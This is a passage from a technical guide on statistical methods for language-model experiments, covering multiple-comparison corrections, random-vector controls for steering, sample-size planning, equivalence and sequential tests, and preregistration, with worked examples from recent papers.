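2. Toss one coin per prompt, and on tails reverse the signs of all five of its differences.
3. Recompute the five t-statistics and keep only the largest absolute value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times.

A behaviour's adjusted p-value is the share of these maxima that are at least as large as its own absolute t-statistic, counting the observed data as one of the repetitions. All of a prompt's differences change sign together, so the simulated data keep the correlations of the real data.

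With many prompts and five uncorrelated behaviours, the 5% threshold is about 2.57 (an ordinary p-value of 0.010), almost the same as Bonferroni's 2.58. It falls to 2.51 (0.012) at a correlation of 0.5 and to 2.27 (0.023) at 0.9. The gain is therefore substantial only for nearly duplicate tests, such as two judges scoring the same answers or two similar steering strengths.

Flipping signs requires the same symmetry as before, but now the five differences must satisfy it jointly. Comparing five modified arms with one unmodified arm can break this symmetry even if no intervention has any effect, because skewed noise in the unmodified arm enters all five differences. Shuffling the six arm labels within each prompt avoids the problem when no arm differs from any other.

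The bootstrap can also account for the correlation between comparisons. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) resamples whole units, such as test questions, 50,000 times and uses the same resamples for all the contrasts on a data set. Its final intervals, however, are Bonferroni intervals, for instance at 99.44% for a family of nine. Recording the largest standardised deviation across the contrasts in each resample would have made use of their correlation with almost no extra computation.

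Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate when tests are independent or have a certain form of positive dependence. One-sided tests of several steering vectors against the same unmodified arm usually meet the second condition, since noise in that arm moves all the estimates the same way. No general proof covers correlated two-sided tests, although simulations have shown little inflation of the false discovery rate. Comparing every pair of models creates some negative correlations, because a lucky score for model B raises B's lead over A but lowers C's lead over B.

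A version by Benjamini and Yekutieli is valid under any dependence between the tests. It divides the error rate by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which is about 2.08 for four tests. The thresholds for the four behaviours become 0.006, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.024, and only the first behaviour passes. For a small family, one might as well use Holm, which is also valid under any dependence. It rejects the same single hypothesis here and gives a stronger guarantee, because it limits the chance of making any false rejection.

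### What belongs in a family

No theorem determines which tests belong to a family. Nadaf proposes a useful rule: a family is "a set of tests among which one could have chosen a winner". His study of emergent misalignment compared 17 arms with the same fine-tuned model, and he corrected over all 17 comparisons. The smallest p-value that 10,000 random sign patterns can produce is about 0.0001, so the strongest arms have an adjusted p-value of 0.0017. He left one hypothesis out of the correction because he had fixed it in advance and measured it separately, so no selection could have taken place.

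Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) state their families of comparisons in full in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They steered the model OLMo-3.1-32B towards or away from "social" events, such as a change in a relationship, while it wrote stories. At each of six strengths, they generated 100 stories per condition, including conditions with no steering and with a random direction. All the stories came from one prompt, so the independent unit is the story's random seed and the results apply only to that prompt.

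| Comparisons at one strength | Tests in the family | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Social events, each steering direction against no steering | 2 | Main |
| Social events, each steering direction against the random direction | 2 | Supporting |
| Two other event types against no steering | 4 | Exploratory |
| Two other event types against the random direction | 4 | Exploratory |

Each row has its own Holm correction at each strength, so there are 72 corrected tests in 24 families. Jung and colleagues do not correct across strengths, so they call the sweep descriptive. The lack of this correction hardly matters for their main result. At strength 16, steering towards social events raised the share of social events by 17.1 percentage points. This is about seven standard errors, while a Bonferroni correction over all 72 tests would require only 3.4 standard errors.

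In their pilot, with 30 stories per condition, the choice of which comparisons to correct together does affect the conclusions. Steering towards social events raised their share by 12.8 points at strength 16 and by 12.3 at strength 4, and both results were significant after correction within their own strength. Judging by the published intervals, neither would remain significant after a Holm correction over the 12 main comparisons across all six strengths, where the adjusted p-values would be about 0.07 or more.

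#### One primary comparison

A researcher who names one primary comparison can test the main claim at the full 5% level, however many other things they measure. Drug trials also name primary endpoints, but the US FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) asks companies to specify secondary endpoints beforehand too, and to control the error rate over both groups together. It calculates that a trial with ten independent endpoints, each with a 2.5% chance of a false favourable result, has a 22% chance of at least one such result. In language-model papers, "secondary" often means uncorrected, which is closer to what drug regulators call exploratory.

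Labelling tests as primary or secondary works only if the labels don't change after registration. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) discloses that an earlier revision applied the Holm correction to 16 tests when the registered plan named a family of five. That revision treated secondary replications as primary and left out one of the registered primary hypotheses, even though its larger family looks more cautious.

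The drawback of this approach is that a secondary comparison cannot support a confirmatory claim when the primary one fails, even if the secondary p-value is 0.0001. The researcher would need a new experiment to make that claim.

#### A fixed order

A researcher can also rank the comparisons beforehand and test each in order at the full 5% level, stopping at the first result that isn't significant. This controls the family-wise error rate, because the first true null has at most a 5% chance of being rejected, and later comparisons are tested only if it is. The four p-values from earlier are all below 0.05, so this procedure would reject all four nulls in any order, with a stronger guarantee than Benjamini–Hochberg gives. But if the first comparison had given a p-value of 0.06, the researcher could not have rejected any of them.

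Steering strengths have a natural order, so they can be tested in sequence from the strongest, stopping at the first strength where either direction fails. In Jung and colleagues' pilot, this procedure would have confirmed strengths 32 and 16 and stopped at 8, so the increase at strength 4 could not have been confirmed. Starting from the strongest works badly if strong steering destroys the text, as it did for another model in the pilot, Gemma-4-31B, whose stories at strengths 16 and 32 were all degenerate.

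#### One correction over everything

Correcting over every test removes the need to trust the researcher's labels. The software library *evalci* does this by default when it compares several models. Its example uses nine models' published scores on MMLU and corrects over all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking are not significant after correction, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Without correction, the usual normal formula gives these gaps p-values between about 0.017 and 0.029. Only the overall scores were public, so the example treats the models' answers as unpaired. A paired analysis might find more significant differences.

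Applying Holm to all 36 pairs gave the same three adjusted values as applying it to just the eight neighbouring pairs would have, because the other 28 pairs are so far apart that Holm rejects them before it reaches the close ones. A large family does reduce power when many of its effects are null or doubtful. The running example's p-value of about 0.001 would survive Bonferroni over some 45 comparisons but not over 72, and planning for a larger family requires more prompts. A researcher who has to correct for every extra test may also leave out useful controls.

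#### When the family is chosen

Researchers have to choose which tests form a family before they see the results. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) declared its main family of 24 tests, eight contrasts in each of three models, in code before any p-value was visible, because "a family chosen afterwards is not a correction". *Reading Too much into Context* defined its families retrospectively, with ten tests for open-weight models and six for closed-weight models. Its reason for separating them, that the models differ in training and evaluation interface, is sensible. But the split also relaxes Holm's first threshold for the closed-weight models from 0.0031 to 0.0083, and a reader cannot tell whether the results influenced the split.

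### The case against routine correction

Some statisticians reject routine correction for multiple comparisons altogether. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that no adjustments are needed, because the hypothesis that every effect is zero is seldom plausible and guarding against it makes researchers miss real effects. Other critics add that the evidence about refusals should not depend on whether the study also measured flattery. The family of tests also has no natural boundary, since it is hard to say why one paper's tests belong together but a laboratory's tests over a year do not.

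The usual reply is that correction accounts for how researchers select which results to report. If the researcher would have reported the estimate for refusals anyway, its meaning doesn't depend on what else was measured. If it appears in the abstract because it was the largest of 20, it is probably too large, just as the best of 20 useless settings appeared to lower agreement by 0.056. This also limits the family to tests whose results could have been chosen for the same abstract, which excludes tests from last year's paper.

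A paper that leads with its most striking result needs to correct for multiple comparisons. A paper can skip the correction if it reports every comparison with its interval and singles none out, provided that readers remember to expect one false positive per 20 true nulls.

Andrew Gelman and others prefer to replace multiple-comparisons correction with a multilevel model, which pulls each estimate towards the average of all the comparisons. If the true effects have variance $\sigma^2$ across comparisons, an estimate with standard error $\mathrm{SE}$ keeps a fraction $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \mathrm{SE}^2)$ of its distance from that average. With a standard error of 0.024 and a $\sigma$ of 0.012, an effect that appears to be 0.05 larger than average shrinks to 0.01 larger. This directly corrects exaggerated estimates, whereas p-value adjustments leave them unchanged. The method works well for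 20 layers of one model but is harder to justify for four unrelated behaviours, and it does not hold the false-positive rate at a chosen level.

### Testing against the control arm

A steering vector might change behaviour simply because it disturbs the model, so researchers often add a control arm that receives a random vector of the same length. A common mistake is to test each arm against the unmodified model, find a significant effect for the real vector but not for the random one, and conclude that the real vector has a larger effect.

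Suppose that in the running example the random vector lowers agreement by 0.03, with an effect variance of 0.01. Its standard error is 0.018 and its p-value is 0.10. The real vector lowers agreement by 0.08, with a p-value of 0.001. The comparison that matters is between the two steered arms, and the unmodified arm drops out of it:

$$(\text{real} - \text{unmodified}) - (\text{random} - \text{unmodified}) = \text{real} - \text{random}.$$

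The difference is −0.05. If the two vectors' effects are unrelated across prompts, its standard error is $\sqrt{(0.04 + 0.01 + 0.03)/122} \approx 0.026$, and the p-value is 0.053. The experiment has shown that the real vector works, but not quite that it works better than a random one.

Even a large gap between two p-values can be weak evidence that the effects differ. Gelman's *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) considers two identical experiments with p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. The estimates are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero, but the difference between them is only 1.1 standard errors from zero. Statistics Done Wrong's *When differences in significance aren't significant differences* says that a huge proportion of neuroscience papers make the mistake of inferring a difference between two effects because only one is significant. It gives the example of a well-known study that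 linked men's homosexuality to their number of older brothers, but not older sisters, because only the first effect was significant. The same mistake can occur with subgroups of prompts, so a researcher who wants to say that steering works on health claims but not on history claims has to test the difference between the two effects.

Jung and colleagues test the real direction against the random one. This comparison is necessary because, at strengths 16 and 32, the random direction itself reduced the share of social events. Part of the reduction from steering away from social events may therefore be due to disturbance alone. The increase from steering towards them is larger when measured against the random direction than against no steering. Both effects remained in the direct comparison.

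*GEMS* (2026), which steers a model along several meanings at once, instead compares two counts. Its real vectors reliably raised the probability of the intended words in 6 of 6 conditions, while random vectors had a significant effect in 4 of 18. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 18, so the random vectors probably had some effect, and one of them lowered the probability in 45 of 50 cases. The real vectors succeeded in 77% of cases on average, but the best random condition reached 76%. A paired test on the same 50 cases would be far more informative than the two counts.

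A direct test adds little when two effects are very far apart. In Nadaf's main experiment, removing the real subspace raised the alignment score by 59.4 points and removing a random one raised it by 0.9. That gap is at least 30 standard errors, whatever the correlation between the two estimates. In a later experiment, he prevented fine-tuning from changing a chosen part of the weights. Protecting the real part lowered a measure of misalignment by 0.541, and protecting a random part lowered it by 0.149. The first effect was only modestly significant (one-sided p = 0.033), so we can't tell from these figures whether the effects of the two constraints differ.

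### How many random directions

A test against one random vector supports a claim only about that vector. Claiming that the real direction has a larger effect than random directions in general requires several random vectors, with the direction as the unit of analysis. If the real vector has a larger effect than all $B$ random ones, its one-sided p-value is $1/(B+1)$. With three random vectors, as in *GEMS*, the smallest possible p-value is 0.25. Gao and colleagues subtracted the effect of each of five random vectors separately. The average standardised effect for the original answer labels varied only from 4.84 to 5.06, so the choice of random vector made little difference. Even so, the smallest possible p-value with five random vectors is about 0.17.

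*SteerCheck* compares a vector against sycophancy with three kinds of control: unrestricted random directions, random directions within the eight main dimensions of the model's activations, and vectors rebuilt from the original training pairs after randomly swapping the two sides of each pair. A first run with 100 draws of each could not reach the chosen 1% level, because the Holm correction for three tests triples the smallest possible p-value from 1/101 to about 0.03, so the final run used 320 draws of each.

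No draw of the first two kinds matched the real vector's average effect, but four of the rebuilt vectors exceeded it, which gives a p-value of 5/321, or 0.016. All four pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector, so this control is demanding, and failing it is weak evidence that the effect is nonspecific.

Holm is the right correction for separate claims about each kind of control, but the single claim that the vector beats all three needs no correction. If any one of the three nulls is true, that claim is false, and the researcher can make it only by rejecting that null, which happens at most 1% of the time when each test uses the 1% level. Likewise, in the running example, a researcher who will claim success only if steering lowers agreement relative to both the unmodified model and a random vector can test each comparison at the full 5% level.

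## Choosing the number of prompts and samples in advance

The number of prompts needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting, the false-positive rate, the power, and the variance of the prompt-level differences. The smallest effect worth detecting is a practical judgement. Suppose a developer would deploy a steering vector only if it lowered agreement with false claims by at least eight percentage points. The experiment should then be able to detect an effect of 0.08.

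### From the smallest effect to the number of prompts

A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null when the average difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a power of 80%, the estimate has to pass that threshold in 80% of experiments, so the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The effect therefore has to equal 2.80 standard errors. Substituting the formula for the standard error of a paired difference and solving for $N$ gives

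$$N = \frac{(z_{\text{error}} + z_{\text{power}})^2}{\delta^2}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{W_0 + W_1}{K}\right),$$

where the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. In the running example, $\tau^2$ is 0.04 and the two within-prompt variances add up to 0.30. A Bonferroni correction for four comparisons tests each at 1.25%, which raises 1.96 to 2.50.

| Samples per prompt in each arm | Variance of a difference | Prompts for one comparison | Prompts for four comparisons |
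|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 417 | 593 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 172 | 244 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 86 | 122 |
| Unlimited | 0.04 | 50 | 70 |

The running example uses 122 test prompts, the last column's figure for ten samples. The t-test's heavier tails add two to four prompts to each figure. Halving the target effect quadruples the number of prompts, so detecting an effect of 0.04 with ten samples and one comparison would take 344 prompts.

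A common shortcut is to make the experiment just large enough for the target effect to equal two standard errors. That gives only about 50% power, because the estimate falls short of the true effect half the time. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) use this rule to explain a limit of their fine-tuning method, which adjusts a few of a model's parameters and scores each candidate on 256 mathematics problems. They calculate that distinguishing two candidates whose scores differ by one percentage point takes about 61 evaluations of each. Reaching 80% power would take about twice as many.

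Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With 30 prompts and ten samples per prompt, the standard error is 0.048, so only estimates beyond about 0.095 are significant. If the true effect is 0.08, the estimate will be significant 38% of the time, and every significant estimate will exaggerate the effect.

Sample-size software may assume a different design. The standard power calculation in *evalci* compares two independent proportions and has no input for the effect variance or for repeated samples. For rates of 0.30 and 0.22, it gives 468 items per arm. This is slightly more than needed with one sample per prompt, because the calculation ignores the pairing. But if a researcher takes 468 to be the number of answers and collects ten from each of 47 prompts, the power is about 54%.

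### The cost of a new prompt

The table leaves open which row to choose. Suppose a new prompt costs $c$ times as much as a pair of samples, one from each arm. The total cost is proportional to $N(c + K)$, and the required $N$ is proportional to $\tau^2 + (W_0 + W_1)/K$. Multiplying the two gives

$$(c + K)\left(\tau^2 + \frac{W_0+W_1}{K}\right) = \text{constant} + K\tau^2 + \frac{c\,(W_0+W_1)}{K},$$

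which is smallest at

$$K = \sqrt{c \times \frac{W_0 + W_1}{\tau^2}}.$$

In the running example, this is $\sqrt{7.5c}$, which is about 3 when a prompt costs as much as one pair of samples and about 12 when it costs as much as 20 pairs. The costs below are for one comparison at 80% power, in units of the cost of one pair.

| Samples per prompt in each arm | Prompts | Cost if prompts are free | Cost at a ratio of 1 | Cost at a ratio of 20 |
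|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 417 | 417 | 834 | 8,757 |
| 3 | 172 | 516 | 688 | 3,956 |
| 10 | 86 | 860 | 946 | 2,580 |
| 12 | 80 | 960 | 1,040 | 2,560 |
| 30 | 62 | 1,860 | 1,922 | 3,100 |

The cost changes little near the best $K$, so a rough guess at the ratio is enough. The running example's ten samples would be best at a ratio of about 13, which is plausible if someone has to write each false claim and check that it is false. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) traces the square-root rule to Cochran's 1977 work on survey sampling. The paper uses recorded computing times as costs, which is easy to copy for samples but leaves out human work on prompts.

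The best $K$ for a comparison can be very different from the best $K$ for a single model's score. For programming problems, Zhou and colleagues found that the within-prompt variance was only 0.28 times the variance between problems, compared with 7.5 times in the running example. The ratio is higher in the running example partly because pairing cancels the difficulty that both arms share. With a ratio of 0.28, the best number of runs per problem is $0.53\sqrt{c}$, where $c$ is the cost of a problem relative to one run. The five runs that Zhou and colleagues used would therefore be optimal only if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as a run.

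### One completion per prompt

Kulkarni and colleagues state that a fixed number of completions is most informative when each comes from a different prompt. In ten models, they measured correlations of 0.03 to 0.67 between completions of the same prompt, so four completions of one prompt gave as much information as 3.7 to 1.3 independent ones. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a measure of distance between models.

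When additional prompts take no extra effort to obtain, the square-root rule favours one sample pair per prompt. For a fixed total number of pairs, the variance of the average difference rises with $K$, the number of pairs per prompt, whenever the effect varies between prompts. Spreading the running example's 1,220 pairs over 1,220 prompts would reduce the standard error from 0.024 to 0.017.

In both papers, the rule depends on having more prompts readily available. Kulkarni and colleagues draw from training sets with thousands of problems whose answers a program can check, so adding a problem takes no extra work. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* assumes that obtaining more independent prompts requires no separate resources. A researcher with a large, suitable benchmark should likewise normally use one sample per prompt. The t-test remains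 valid, although the researcher can't then separate variation in the effect from sampling noise.

A language model can also write thousands of prompts cheaply, but the rule favours new claims, not near-copies or rewordings of old ones.

### When prompts run out

When the supply of prompts is limited, a researcher can gain precision only by drawing more samples per prompt, and the gains soon level off. To detect an effect of 0.08 with 80% power in one comparison, a researcher with 60 prompts needs 34 samples per prompt in each arm. With 50 prompts the researcher needs about 390, and with 49 no number of samples is enough. At that point the researcher has to accept a larger target effect, find more prompts, or limit the claim to the prompts tested.

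*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows this limit on MMLU. The usual strategy of using as many questions as possible stopped reducing the error once every question was used. Dividing the model calls between questions and different wordings of the instructions roughly halved the error.

If the claim concerns a fixed list of prompts, the variance between prompts matters only when the researcher tests part of the list. For a random sample of $M$ items from a list of $N_0$, *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) multiplies the usual between-item term by $1 - M/N_0$, which is zero when the sample includes the whole list.

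The researcher can then give more samples to the prompts with the noisiest answers. *Position* (2025) recommends Neyman allocation, which gives each question samples in proportion to the standard deviation of its scores, estimated from a small first round. With yes-or-no answers, a small first round can miss the variation in a prompt's answers. If a model agrees with a claim 10% of the time, three first-round answers will be identical in 73% of cases. The usual estimate of the standard deviation is then zero, and the prompt gets no more samples. If the prompt gets 27 more samples in the other cases and the researcher averages all the answers, the estimated agreement rate will be about 3.5% on average instead of 10%. Giving every prompt the same number of samples avoids this problem.

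### Variances from the tuning prompts

The researcher estimates the variance in the formula by running the chosen intervention on the tuning prompts, computing one difference per prompt, and taking the variance of those differences. If the test will use the same $K$ as the tuning run, this variance replaces the whole bracket in the formula. For a different $K$, the researcher first subtracts the sampling noise, $(W_0 + W_1)/K$ at the tuning $K$, to get $\tau^2$, then recomputes the bracket with the new $K$.

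Adding tuning prompts improves these estimates more than adding samples does. Zhou and colleagues used pilots of two or three runs on half their problems to predict the intraclass correlation on the other half. The average error was 0.09 to 0.11, compared with 0.08 when the pilots used all five runs.

Even 79 tuning prompts leave a lot of uncertainty about the effect variance. If the differences are normally distributed and their estimated variance is 0.07, the 95% confidence interval for their true variance runs from 0.052 to 0.098. Subtracting 0.03 for sampling noise gives a range of about 0.022 to 0.068 for the effect variance. The power of the running example, with 122 prompts and a 1.25% significance level, depends heavily on where the effect variance falls in that range.

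| Effect variance | Power for an effect of 0.08 | Power for an effect of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93% | 68% |
| 0.04 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.06 | 67% | 39% |

If the effect variance is 0.06, the researcher can restore 80% power for an effect of 0.08 by using 157 prompts, which requires 3,140 answers. Keeping the 122 prompts and drawing 30 samples per prompt from each arm would also work, but requires 7,320. A reasonable precaution is to plan with a variance that, judging by the tuning data, the true value has only a 20% chance of exceeding. Here that variance is 0.081, which requires 142 prompts.

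### Why the tuning effect should not be the target

The tuning prompts are a poor source for the expected effect, because the effect measured on them is usually too large after a search over settings. Even the best of 20 settings with no real effect appeared to lower agreement by 0.056.

Kulkarni and colleagues found the same exaggeration. Their search makes about 500 noisy evaluations and returns the candidate with the best estimated score. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had little room to improve, the search with four adjustable parameters gave an estimated gain of 2.3 percentage points on the training problems, but accuracy fell by 0.4 and 1.0 points on two held-out benchmarks. For the base version of the model, which had more room to improve, the estimated gain was 9.2 points and the held-out gains were 9.8 and 10.3. The exaggeration was therefore serious only where the true gain was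 small compared with the noise, which is also where a power calculation matters most.

An intervention with a single setting has the same problem in a milder form. With 79 tuning prompts, the estimated effect has a standard error of 0.03, so a true effect of 0.08 could easily appear as 0.11. The formula would then give 46 prompts for one comparison, and the real power would be 54%. If the effect appeared as 0.05, the formula would give 220 prompts. The smallest effect worth detecting doesn't depend on chance error in the tuning estimate. The tuning effect is still useful for deciding whether to run the test, because an intervention that barely works on its own tuning prompts is a poor candidate for testing.

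### Claims of no change

Researchers often want to show that an intervention did not change some behaviour, for instance that steering against flattery did not make the model refuse harmless requests. A non-significant result isn't enough to show this. With 20 prompts and ten samples per arm, an estimated change of zero would have a 95% interval of about ±0.12, which includes changes large enough to matter.

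A claim of no change needs a margin, the largest change the researcher would still regard as negligible. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.05 consists of two one-sided tests, which have to reject both the hypothesis that the effect is −0.05 or lower and the hypothesis that it is +0.05 or higher. Each test uses the 5% level, with no correction for multiple testing, because the claim requires both rejections. The result is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.05 and +0.05.

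If the true effect is zero, an unlucky estimate can fail on either side, so 80% power allows a 10% failure rate on each. The two $z$ values are then 1.645 and 1.28:

$$N = \frac{(1.645 + 1.28)^2 \times 0.07}{0.05^2} \approx 240.$$

The requirement of 240 prompts assumes ten samples per prompt and the running example's variances. With 122 prompts, the test would succeed only 34% of the time, even if the average effect were zero. A true effect of 0.02, still well inside the margin, would raise the requirement to 481 prompts. If only an increase in refusals would be harmful, the researcher can drop one of the two tests and use 174 prompts.

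If an intervention does not change the model's behaviour on any prompt, its effect variance is zero, and the two-sided claim requires only 103 prompts. The test concerns only the average effect, so an intervention that raises refusals on half the prompts and lowers them equally on the rest could also pass. Any claim of equivalence should therefore report the spread of the per-prompt differences.

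The researcher has to set the margin before seeing the results, based on the consequences of a change. Otherwise, they could always pick a margin just wide enough to contain the interval. A small effect can be both statistically significant and equivalent to zero. For example, an estimate of −0.03 with a standard error of 0.01 has a 90% interval from −0.046 to −0.014, which excludes zero but stays within the margin.

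### Stopping early

A fixed sample size can waste samples if the effect is large. But a researcher who repeats the usual test as data come in and stops at the first significant result gets too many false positives. With five equally spaced tests, each at the 5% level, the overall false positive rate is about 14%.

If the looks are few and planned, a stricter threshold at each look controls the false positive rate. With two equally spaced looks, testing each at 2.9% keeps the overall rate at 5%. In the running example with one comparison, this design needs up to 96 prompts instead of 86. But if the true effect is 0.08, it stops at 48 prompts in 46% of experiments and uses about 74 prompts on average.

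A test based on betting lets the researcher check the results after every prompt. The researcher starts with a notional wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis that steering doesn't lower agreement. Each new prompt gets one answer from each arm. If only the unmodified model agrees with the false claim, the wealth grows by 23%. If only the steered model agrees, it shrinks by 23%. Otherwise it stays the same. Under the null, losses are at least as likely as gains, so the expected wealth never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the researcher can reject the null as soon as it does. Statisticians call the wealth at each check an e-value.

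This flexibility lowers the power at a given number of prompts. In the running example, about half of these experiments would stop within 250 prompts and 64% within 329, whereas a one-sided test with a fixed size of 329 prompts and one sample per arm would have 80% power. The figures for betting are optimistic because they use the best stake for this example, 23%, which the researcher would not know in advance.

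Early stopping also exaggerates the estimate. Suppose the bet succeeds at the 100th prompt, and the arms gave different answers on 35 of the 100. At least 26 of those differences must favour steering, so the estimated drop is at least 0.17, about twice the true effect.

#### The behavioural-shift audit

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) uses betting to let a regulator or developer check whether a model still behaves like an approved version. At each step, both models answer a new prompt once, and a scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1. A small neural network, trained only on earlier scores, sets the bet on the new pair of scores. The audit reports a change when the wealth reaches 20.

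In their main experiments, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models on unsafe answers and scored the toxicity of the models' outputs. With up to 2,000 prompts, the audit detected nearly 80% of even the altered versions closest to the original. When they compared each model with itself using different random seeds, the false positive rate stayed below 5% over 24 repetitions. They processed prompts in batches of 100, so the audit could stop only at the end of a batch.

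The sampling unit is the prompt, since each step uses a new prompt and takes one answer from each model. Treating ten answer pairs from one prompt as ten separate bets would break the guarantee for the average null. The network could learn from the first few pairs how steering affects that prompt, then bet profitably on the rest even if the average effect across prompts were zero. If every step repeated the Great Wall prompt, any effect of steering on that prompt's agreement rate would eventually push the wealth past 20. To use ten samples per prompt, the researcher should average them and place one bet.

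Under the audit's null hypothesis, the scores pooled over prompts have the same distribution in both models. For yes-or-no scores, this is the average null. For graded scores, it is stricter than the average null, because the spread can change while the mean stays the same. It is still weaker than the sharp null, because changes on different prompts can cancel out.

Richter and colleagues also allow a tolerance, so that the audit ignores small changes. They set it by measuring the distance produced by a harmless change, such as using different sampling settings for the same model. The distance is the largest difference in average output between the two sets of scores that any neural network of a given kind can produce, so it is hard to convert into percentage points. For two of the fine-tuned versions, the estimated distance kept rising as they added data, until they had used the whole dataset.

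A positive result means that the change exceeds the tolerance, but a negative result doesn't establish that the change is within it, because the audit may have included too few prompts. To show that the change is within the tolerance, the researcher has to use an equivalence test and reject the opposite null hypothesis, that the change is too large.

Later work has extended the approach. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets the auditor use earlier results to choose both the test cases and when to stop. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) proves that established methods for changing a trial midway are formally equivalent to tests built on sequential e-values. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) keeps a separate wealth for each candidate setting of a model and bets against the hypothesis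 that the setting's risk is above a limit. Rejecting that hypothesis certifies the setting as acceptable, so the method can support a claim that an intervention did no serious harm.

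## Fixing the analysis before the test prompts are opened

Testing on unused prompts removes the bias that comes from choosing settings on the tuning prompts, but only if the researcher runs the test once and accepts the result. The test in the running example needs only 2,440 short answers, so a researcher who dislikes the first result can easily run it again.

Suppose steering has no average effect, but its effect varies between prompts. A researcher runs the test five times with new random seeds and reports a reduction if any run shows a significant one. The five results are correlated because the prompts stay the same, but the researcher will report a false reduction in about 9% of experiments, instead of the 2.5% expected with a single run.

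### Ways to choose a held-out result

Seeds are only one of the things a researcher can change after seeing a result. A written plan can rule out each of them.

| What the researcher could change | Entry in the plan that prevents it |
|---|---|
| The random seed, by running the test again | One run with listed seeds, and a rule for resuming after a crash |
| The judge | The judge model's version, instructions and cut-off |
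| The unit of analysis | The cluster each prompt belongs to, and the exact test |
| Which prompts count | A list of prompt identifiers, and the only permitted reasons for excluding one |
| When to stop | N and K, or a sequential design |
| Which comparisons to correct for | The comparison family |
| Which held-out set to report | Every held-out set, and how the results combine |

The last row matters because, with three held-out sets, an intervention that does nothing will still show a significant reduction on at least one of them about 7% of the time.

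The alternative analyses in *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) show how much such choices can matter. Gringras put medical questions to six language models, including 22 questions in two versions, one from a patient and one from a doctor. He scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how much important information it left out. Under his main scoring procedure, answers to patients scored 0.38 worse than answers to doctors, averaged over five of the models. When four judge models used a different rubric, partly on different samples of answers, the gaps were 0.30, 0.22, 0.16 and 0.07. The intervals for the last two included zero.

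The choice of unit of analysis made a similar difference when Gringras tested whether the gap was concentrated in advice that safety training might discourage. The p-value was below 0.0001 when he treated every graded item of advice as independent, 0.0008 when he used the 40 combinations of question pair and model as units, and 0.07 when he used the eight question pairs.

For one model, GPT-5.2, the direction of the result depended on how empty answers were handled. The model often returned no text for the doctor's version. Giving empty answers the worst score made it look 0.52 worse for doctors, while excluding them made it look 0.41 worse for patients.

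### A plan for the running example

The researcher writes the plan after finishing all work on the tuning prompts and before generating any answers to the calibration or test prompts.

| Entry | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | Steering lowers average agreement with false claims, over claims collected in the same way as these 300 |
| Prompts and clusters | Identifiers of the 99 calibration and 122 test prompts, assigned at random. Each has a different false claim and is its own cluster |
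| Model | Hash of the weights file, software version, temperature and maximum answer length |
| Intervention | Hash of the steering vector, its layer and its strength |
| Sample size | N = 122 and K = 10 in each arm, in one run that mixes requests from both arms |
| Score | 1 if the answer agrees with the false claim and 0 otherwise, according to one named judge model with fixed instructions |
| Main test | Two-sided paired t-test on the 122 prompt-level differences |
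| Comparison family | Four behaviours scored on the same answers: agreeing, refusing, praising the user and expressing doubt. Holm correction at 5% |
| Conformal check | Number of test prompts above the 10% threshold, with a fixed seed for breaking ties. It describes how the changes are spread and can't support or overturn the claim |
| Missing answers | Repeat only requests that failed for technical reasons. Score other unreadable answers as 0, then repeat the main test with those in the modified arm scored as 1 |
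| Decision rule | Claim a reduction if the average difference is negative and the adjusted p-value is at most 0.05 under both treatments of unreadable answers |
| Wording if the result is null | "We did not establish a change in average agreement. The 95% interval for the change runs from … to …" |

The entry on missing answers needs the most thought. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, publish a template for such plans, with fields for what counts as a valid answer and when to exclude a model. In their own study, they reran each invalid answer once, dropped it if the rerun also failed, and excluded any model with more than half its answers invalid.

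That rule is riskier for an intervention, because steering may cause the unreadable answers. Rerunning has much the same effect as dropping, since it usually replaces an unreadable answer with a readable one. Scoring unreadable answers both ways, as in the plan, prevents garbled text from being mistaken for a reduction in agreement.

The maximum answer length belongs in the plan for a related reason. Of the 86 empty answers that GPT-5.2 gave in Gringras's main run, 85 had used the full 2,048-token limit. He did not record why generation stopped, so he can't tell whether the model ran out of tokens or a filter removed its text.

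A researcher who uses two judges also needs a rule for when they disagree. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026), two judge models score every output, and a person settles the verdict when the judges' disagreement in a round exceeds 25%.

Writing the null result in advance makes it harder to describe a disappointing estimate as "a trend towards" less agreement. If the estimated change were −0.02, for example, the interval would run from about −0.07 to +0.03. This would exclude the drop of 0.08 that the researcher was looking for, but not a drop of 0.05. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) prepared fallback wording for every claim in *Strangers to Themselves*.

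### Registration and file hashes

A researcher registers a plan by submitting it to an independent service, such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted, that records the date and keeps an unchangeable copy.

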